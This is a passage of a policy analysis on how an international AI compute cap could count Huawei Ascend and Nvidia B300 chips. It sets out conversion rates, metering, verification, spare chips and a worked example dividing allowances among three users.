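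If the conversion factor depends on the job a chip does, owners have a reason to misstate the job. Suppose a regulator adopted Cunningham's estimates and a centre declared 10,000 Ascends as training chips. They would count as 1,000 to 1,250 GB300s, but if the centre then used them to serve customers, they would do the work of about 3,000 to 3,450. The regulator could remove this incentive by always applying the factor that counts the chip most heavily. Every Ascend would then count as a serving chip, which would overstate the capacity of a centre that really trains on them.

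Sandbagging, or deliberately testing badly, is harder to stop. A regulator could ignore the owner's test and use the best published result for that chip, so a single owner would gain nothing by submitting old software. But DeepSeek could still keep its fastest code private, smaller operators would have their chips counted at a performance level they cannot reach, and regulators would have to update the factor as software improved.

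### Operations metered in use

If a cap counted the work chips do, idle chips would not use up a user's allowance. The Chinese cloud company 九章云极 (DataCanvas) already sells computing by the amount of work done. Its chairman, Fang Lei, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that one unit is 312 teraFLOPS for one hour, by analogy with a kilowatt-hour. That rate matches the FP16 rating of Nvidia's older A100, and an hour at that rate is about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. Fang says that customers other than developers of foundation models rarely use more than 20 percent of their GPUs in a single line of business. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but if he is right, a capacity cap would count at least five times the computing such a customer uses.

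Under the MIRI agreement, a developer planning a run above 10²² operations must submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total operations, and inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run at the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a broader method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips do, an outside party checks a sample, and the centre shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain to have carried out a forbidden run.

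The share of chip-hours a centre must account for depends on its size. The state centre in the running example has 19,800 Ascend 950DTs, rated at about 20 quintillion FP8 operations per second. If 15 percent of its chip-hours over 90 days went unexplained, the chips could perform 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations in those hours at 30 percent utilization, nearly seven times MIRI's limit for new training. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, the centre would have to account for about 98 percent of its chip-hours.

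A user could label a training run as serving, or spread it over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking declared work by rerunning part of it in a data centre that both sides trust, but no such facility exists yet. They think it would be hard to identify the work from power readings alone, especially when a government is trying to hide it.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about restricting the links between groups of chips. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast internal links but external links too slow to exchange training results. By the same assumptions, 128 Ascend 950DTs would need about 300 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a few unexplained weeks would matter much less. They expect such a group to remain good at generating text. This may be less true of Ascends, because Huawei makes up for weaker chips with wide, fast networks. In Huawei's 2025 serving test,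 the chips that handled prefill had to pass intermediate results to a separate set of chips that handled decode.

China already has some of the reporting a cap would require. The industry ministry's computing platform links systems in all 31 provinces, Xinhua reported in September. A separate trial platform had brought more than 60 percent of national computing power under unified monitoring by August, according to 香港01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*. Xiamen's specification for its city platform includes a daily report of indicators. These systems are meant to match supply with demand, so a cap would give operators a new reason to falsify their reports, and foreign inspectors would need a way to check them.

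### Chip counts, memory and power

Physical quantities are the hardest for an owner to hide, and some can be measured without the owner's cooperation. Satellite images can show a large cooling plant, and utilities record how much electricity they sell. Guangdong's plan already uses energy efficiency and carbon emissions as conditions for approving and inspecting computing facilities, according to 凤凰网财经.

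Chip counts, memory bandwidth and electrical power are poor measures of computing capacity. A count of chips would treat a B300 and a 950DT as equal. Memory bandwidth tracks serving performance fairly well but would count a 950PR as 40 percent of a 950DT, although both use the same compute die. The computing done with a given amount of power depends on the machine's efficiency. In China's national figures, electricity use follows computing capacity only loosely. Computing facilities used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 30 percent more than in 2024, Xinhua reported. Official AI computing capacity roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, if the 177 percent annual growth that 香港01 reports for June 2026 is correct. The electricity total also covers ordinary servers, which hide much of the change.

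An owner could exploit the differences in efficiency between chips. A centre that declared 10,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 950DTs would be expected to draw about 32 megawatts. If it secretly installed H100s instead, it could run roughly 30,000 of them on the same electricity, and the meter reading would look normal. Electricity use would also be harder to check if the centre had its own supply. Guangdong wants to explore connecting computing facilities directly to offshore wind, nuclear and hydrogen power, and to support undersea data centres.

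These quantities are better used to test a declaration than to set the allowance. If a site draws 45 megawatts when its declared chips need 32, inspectors can ask why and examine the chips on site. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips from the factory, because secret data centres may be hard to find and several small ones can work together. Most of the supply chain for Nvidia chips lies outside China, but to track Ascends, inspectors would need access to SMIC's production lines and a record of the foreign dies and memory Huawei had already stockpiled.

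## One allowance divided among three users: a worked example

No national compute cap exists, but suppose China had accepted one measured in Total Processing Performance and given three users 10,000 H100-equivalents each. A state-funded centre may hold only Chinese chips, so it buys the Ascend 950DT. A private firm holds Nvidia's B300. A university fills half of its allowance with each chip. The results below are calculated from published ratings and ratios, not measured.

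An allowance of 10,000 H100-equivalents is 158.4 million TPP. Each 950DT uses 8,000 TPP and each B300 uses 54,000. The table gives delivered work in B300 equivalents, using Cunningham's estimates that one GB300 does the work of 2.9 to 3.3 Ascends in serving and 8 to 10 in training.

| User | Chips | Serving, in B300s | Training, in B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| State centre | 19,800 Ascends | 6,000–6,800 | 2,000–2,500 |
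| Private firm | 2,933 B300s | 2,933 | 2,933 |
| University | 9,900 Ascends and 1,467 B300s | 4,500–4,900 | 2,500–2,700 |

The centre does 2.0 to 2.3 times as much serving as the firm, but only 0.68 to 0.84 times as much training. The university falls between them on both measures. It can't easily combine its two kinds of chip in one training run, though, so its largest run would use 1,467 B300s, half as many as the firm's.

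The centre holds 6.75 Ascends for every B300 the firm holds. It can do more than the firm on any task where fewer than 6.75 Ascends match a B300, and less on any task that takes more. Most users do both kinds of task. If a day of serving on one B300 is worth as much as a day of training on it, the centre would match the firm overall by spending between a tenth and a quarter of its time on serving.

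At the prices Epoch AI assumes ($20,000 for a 950DT and about $40,000 for a B300), filling the allowance costs the centre $396 million and the firm $117 million.

The firm's holding is the least realistic part of the example. Nvidia is not allowed to sell the B300 to China, and in November 2026 it told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed products there either, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). The firm would therefore have to buy its B300s on the grey market. A public university could probably hold B300s only if its data centre had escaped the ban on foreign chips in state-funded projects.

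### Rechecking the serving ratio

Cunningham's ratios are for the rack-mounted GB300, so they apply to the firm only if the GB300 and the B300 perform similarly. NVIDIA's published results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, suggest that they do for models like DeepSeek's. Each GB300 produced about 8,660 tokens per second when serving DeepSeek-R1, and each B300 produced about 8,790. But the GB300 was 56 percent faster on a model that reads both images and text.

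The same results allow a check against DeepSeek's live traffic, where each Nvidia chip earned 2.7 times as much as an Ascend. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, thinks the Nvidia chip was a B200 or GB200. A B300 was 1.2 times as fast as a B200 in the R1 test, so the ratio of a B300 to an Ascend would be about 3.2, which is inside Cunningham's range.

DeepSeek's comparison favours the Ascend in one respect, because the Nvidia chips were serving each user faster. Each user received about 138 tokens per second from the Ascends and 239 from the Nvidia chips, according to 香港01. If the Nvidia chips had also run at 138 tokens per second per user, each could have served more people.

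钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* lets us estimate how many more. Its author read both chips' decode speeds off charts DeepSeek published of the two systems running the same model with the same settings.

| Users per chip | Ascend 950DT, tokens per second | B200, tokens per second | Ascend's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 65% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
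| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 38% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

When the Ascend and the B200 give each user the same speed, the Ascend produces 28 to 32 percent as many total tokens per second as the B200, across the speeds that both curves cover. The author concludes that no single ratio holds because the gap widens as more people use the chips, but the rows compare equal numbers of users, who get answers at different speeds. With 32 users, the Ascend gives each about 212 tokens per second and the B200 gives each about 328. At 212 tokens per second per user, the B200 could serve a little over 100 users and produce about 22,000 tokens per second in total, compared with 6,800 for the Ascend, or 31 percent as much.

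So once users get the same speed, the ratio is fairly stable, at a little over three Ascends per B200 or about four per B300. At four to one, the centre's lead over the firm in decode falls to 1.7 times.

The centre's chip count is also uncertain, because it is unclear which version of the 950DT DeepSeek runs. 钛媒体 gives the chip's FP8 speed as 804 teraFLOPS, which matches the 28-core version, while TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives 1,034, which matches the 36-core version. 赵's figures fit a 32-core chip instead. He reports that DeepSeek's attention software runs at 425 teraFLOPS on the Ascend in prefill, using 98.5 percent of the available arithmetic. That implies a peak of about 431 teraFLOPS, which the matrix units of a 32-core chip should reach in FP16.

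The allowance covers 23,300 chips if each has 28 cores, 20,400 if each has 32, or 18,100 if each has 36. At 3.2 Ascends per B300, the centre would do 2.5, 2.1 or 1.9 times as much serving as the firm, respectively. It leads in every case, but the size of its lead is much less certain than Cunningham's narrow range suggests.

### Counting in FP8, and better software

If the cap counted FP8 speed, the centre could still hold about 19,800 Ascends, but the firm could hold about 4,200 B300s. The centre's lead over the firm in serving would shrink to between 1.4 and 1.6 times, and it would do only 47 to 59 percent of the firm's training. The university, with 2,100 B300s and 9,900 Ascends, would do 1.2 to 1.3 times the firm's serving and 73 to 79 percent of its training.

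Software can change the result more than the choice of format can. Without the 2.75-fold gain in decode speed that TecnoAndroid reports, the centre's fleet would decode as fast as 2,200 to 2,500 B300s, or 74 to 85 percent of the firm's output. The centre would then trail the firm in both kinds of work, even though its chips and allowance had not changed. This assumes the firm's software stays the same.

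The centre would draw level in training if its Ascends did 19 to 48 percent more work. Huawei gained more than that when it tuned Pangu Ultra MoE, but Cunningham's estimate is already based on the tuned result. Much of any further gain would probably have to come from fewer interruptions.

### Spare and broken chips

So far, the example has assumed that every chip works. Suppose that 400 of the centre's 19,800 Ascends are spares in boxes and 600 of the installed ones are broken. A cap on chips held would count all 19,800, a cap on installed chips 19,400, and a cap on working installed chips 18,800. Under the last rule, the centre could buy another 1,000 chips.

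Counting only working chips seems fairer to owners of unreliable hardware. If 6 percent of the centre's chips and 2 percent of the firm's were broken at any time, the centre could hold about 21,100 Ascends and the firm about 2,990 B300s, with each running its full allowance. But nobody has published comparable failure rates for the two chips. Cunningham's training ratio already allows for time lost to failures, so a regulator who used it and then excluded broken chips would allow for the centre's failures twice.

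More seriously, an owner can repair a broken chip after the inspector has left. If the 1,000 extra Ascends worked, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the MIRI agreement's limit for new training, in about 39 days at 30 percent utilization. A safer rule would count every chip an owner holds until inspectors see it destroyed or the manufacturer takes it back. The definitions in the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* do not mention spare or broken chips.

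Spares would often be worth having even if they counted in full. Suppose 3 percent of eight-chip servers fail each month, which is within the range IBM has reported for its hardware. The centre, with 2,475 servers, would have a failure about every ten hours, and the firm, with 367, would have one about every 66 hours.

If the centre's training run needed every server and saved its progress every half hour, and each repair took four hours, the run would be productive about 57 percent of the time. Using 2 percent of the allowance for 50 spare servers that could take over within 15 minutes would raise that to about 95 percent.

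Partly defective chips are easier to count if the defect dates from the factory. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of Huawei's processor dies and memory stacks meet the full specification, so the company sells the others as weaker versions and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Such a chip can count at its lower rating. Shan and Patel also suspect that some of the versions they found are virtual or exist only for testing, so the version name that software reports may not identify the chip correctly.

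A chip that loses cores after installation should probably keep its original rating, in case the owner can switch them back on.

### One rate for every chip

The simplest remedy is to keep one published rate for each chip and accept that it suits some users better than others. Under TPP, the centre gains if it mainly serves models, and the firm gains if it mainly trains them. A state laboratory that had to train on Ascends would object. So would a foreign government more worried about how many AI services China could run than about how large a model it could train.

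Under this rule, a firm that serves a chatbot gets about twice as much output from its allowance with Ascends, so it might buy them even without the domestic chip mandate, if it could afford the extra chips. A firm that trains large models loses by switching to Ascends, so it has a reason to seek exemptions from the mandate.

A single rate gives owners good reason to improve their software, because the rate stays the same when a chip does more work, so they keep the whole gain.

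The choice of metric can also influence which chips Huawei designs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists two planned versions of the Ascend 960, both rated at 2 petaFLOPS in FP8. In FP4, the 960DT reaches 4 petaFLOPS and the 960PR reaches 8. By TPP, the 960DT counts as 1.01 H100-equivalents and the 960PR as 2.02. The centre's allowance would therefore cover 9,900 of the 960DT or 4,950 of the 960PR, although the two train equally fast in FP8 on paper. Huawei might respond by selling a 960PR with slower FP4. An FP8 count would remove this problem, but it would also allow the firm its larger holding of B300s.

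### Separate rates for training and serving

A regulator could instead count each chip by the performance it delivers. At the midpoints of Cunningham's ranges, one B300 would equal 3.1 Ascends for serving and nine for training. The firm would still hold 2,933 B300s. The centre could hold 26,400 Ascends if it declared them for training, but only about 9,100 if it declared them for serving.

Centres that train would gain a third more chips. Those that serve would have to switch off more than half of their current chips and would object most strongly. The firm would probably support the change, since it would no longer be disadvantaged in serving. The allowance would also stop discouraging firms from obeying the mandate, because training on Ascends would use the same share of it as training on B300s.

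A centre that declared 26,400 Ascends for training but used them for serving would do about 2.9 times as much work as the firm. Foreign parties would therefore ask for continuous proof of how the chips were being used, which neither the centre nor the firm would welcome.

The centre's limit for serving would also depend on the test. If regulators tested each chip with eight users, the Ascend would look nearly as fast as a B200, and the centre could hold about 3,800 Ascends. With 256 users per chip, it could hold about 9,800. A test at a fixed speed per user would be harder to manipulate. It would count four Ascends as one B300, which would allow about 11,700.

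This rule is worse for software than a single rate. Suppose better code cut the serving ratio from 3.1 to 2.5. At the next review, the centre's limit would fall from 9,100 chips to about 7,300, and its output would return to where it started. Publishing code, as DeepSeek did, could lower the limit for every centre that serves models on Ascends, including those that couldn't get the code to run. DeepSeek's competitors might therefore prefer that it kept the code secret.

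### Separate pools for Chinese and imported chips

The three users together hold 29,700 Ascends and 4,400 B300s, and each type totals 15,000 H100-equivalents. The government could make each type a separate pool and let users compete for a share of each. Users' holdings would not change at first, and no one inside China would need to agree on how many Ascends equal a B300.

Pools would make the mandate largely self-enforcing, because the size of the import pool would limit how many foreign chips users could hold. Chinese chipmakers would gain a protected market. Users would keep the benefit of better software, but Huawei might feel less pressure to supply it, because buyers in the domestic pool could switch only to other Chinese makers. American chipmakers would probably see the import pool as a trade quota.

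Private firms would object if the import pool became too small or if they could not fill it. If American controls left a third of it unused, those 5,000 H100-equivalents would cover 9,900 Ascends. Letting users move that allowance to the other pool would again require an exchange rate between the two. Regulators would still have to compare Ascends with Cambricon's chips inside the domestic pool and decide whether an Ascend 910C with Taiwanese dies belongs there.

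If the government gave 80 percent of the total to Chinese chips, the same share as the floor in the reported draft plan, the pools would hold 47,520 Ascends and 1,760 B300s. National serving capacity would rise by 21 to 24 percent, but training capacity would fall by 5 to 12 percent, and the number of B300s available for a single large run would fall by 60 percent.

Users could offset part of the training loss by dividing the work. If the centre and the firm each split their chips' time equally between serving and training, together they would match about 4,500 to 4,900 B300s in serving and 2,500 to 2,700 in training. If the centre did all the serving and the firm all the training, the same chips would do 34 to 40 percent more serving and 8 to 19 percent more training. However, the firm would have to send its customers' data through a state centre, and the centre would have to let the firm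 train the centre's models.

### Metering the work

Under a use cap, the centre and the firm would each receive an allowance measured in operations. At the training speeds in Cunningham's Kimi K3 estimate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take the centre's fleet about 52 days and the firm's about 36.

If the meter counts the operations that go into the model, both users use the same amount of allowance on this run, so the centre gains most. Private firms would object to letting inspectors see their workloads. Foreign parties would object that the rule doesn't limit the number of chips. A centre with five times as many Ascends could finish the run in about ten days, so China could build up a large reserve of chips and use it quickly if it left the agreement.

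If the meter counts rated speed multiplied by running time, the centre uses about 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations of its allowance for the run and the firm uses about 4.2 × 10²⁵. The centre would object, because it uses about twice as much of its allowance for the same model.

Under the first meter, better code saves the centre time and electricity but no allowance. Under the second, doubling the share of operations that reach the model would halve the allowance used, which is probably the strongest incentive to improve software that any of these rules gives owners of Ascends. The mandate is easiest to obey under the first meter, because a firm that moved from B300s to Ascends would take longer to do the same work but use no more of its allowance.

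A meter for serving needs its own unit. At the 97.2 percent cache hit rate in DeepSeek's traffic, a meter that counted every input token would record 36 times as much prompt processing as one that counted only the computed tokens. A meter that counted only arithmetic would record very little use during decode, because chips spend most of that time fetching data. A company that mainly served chatbots could then run a very large fleet on a modest allowance.

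### A discount inside China

The government might prefer to count Ascend chips at less than their rating to reward users who follow the mandate. This need not affect other countries, as long as the national total still counts every chip at its full rating.

Suppose Ascends counted at half their rating inside China. If each user kept an allowance of 10,000, the three could together hold chips rated at 45,000 H100-equivalents, above the national total of 30,000. The government would have to cut each allowance to 6,667. The holdings would change as follows, with full ratings in H100-equivalents in the last two columns.

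| User | Chips without a discount | Chips with a discount | Full rating without | Full rating with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State centre | 19,800 Ascends | 26,400 Ascends | 10,000 | 13,333 |
| Private firm | 2,933 B300s | 1,956 B300s | 10,000 | 6,667 |
| University | 9,900 Ascends, 1,467 B300s | 13,200 Ascends, 978 B300s | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | | | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The discount moves a third of the firm's allowance to the centre and leaves the university's total unchanged. The firm would object, but it would have a strong reason to switch to Ascends. With an allowance of 6,667, it could hold 1,956 B300s or 26,400 Ascends, and the Ascends would match 2,600 to 3,300 B300s for training. If Cunningham's range is right, any discount above about a third would make Ascends the better choice for training as well as serving.

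Foreign parties would still see 30,000 H100-equivalents, so they would have little reason to care how China divided them. But the change would give the national fleet more Ascends and fewer B300s, so it would do 11 to 13 percent more serving and 3 to 6 percent less training.

But if Ascends counted at half their rating in the national total, China could fill a cap of 30,000 with 118,800 of them, which have a combined rating of 60,000. Even in training, where the Ascend is weakest, those chips would do 35 to 69 percent more work than the 8,800 B300s another country could hold under the same cap. In serving, they would do more than four times as much.

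Chinese negotiators could argue that an Ascend delivers less than its rating in training, and Cunningham's estimates would support a discount of 16 to 32 percent. Foreign negotiators could reply that his serving estimates support counting each Ascend at about twice its rating. They would also point out that a discount would leave more compute uncounted as Huawei's output grew. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents of Ascends in 2026, and counting them at half rate would leave 440,000 out of the total in that year alone. Better software, or a stronger chip such as the 960DT, could remove the reason for the discount while it remained in the treaty.

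If the parties agreed that China deserved more room, they could raise its cap instead of discounting Ascends. If Ascends made up half of the fleet's full rating, counting them at half rate would let China hold 40,000 H100-equivalents under a cap of 30,000. A cap of 40,000 with every chip counted at its full rating would allow the same fleet, without letting it grow to 60,000 if China later replaced all its Nvidia chips with Ascends.
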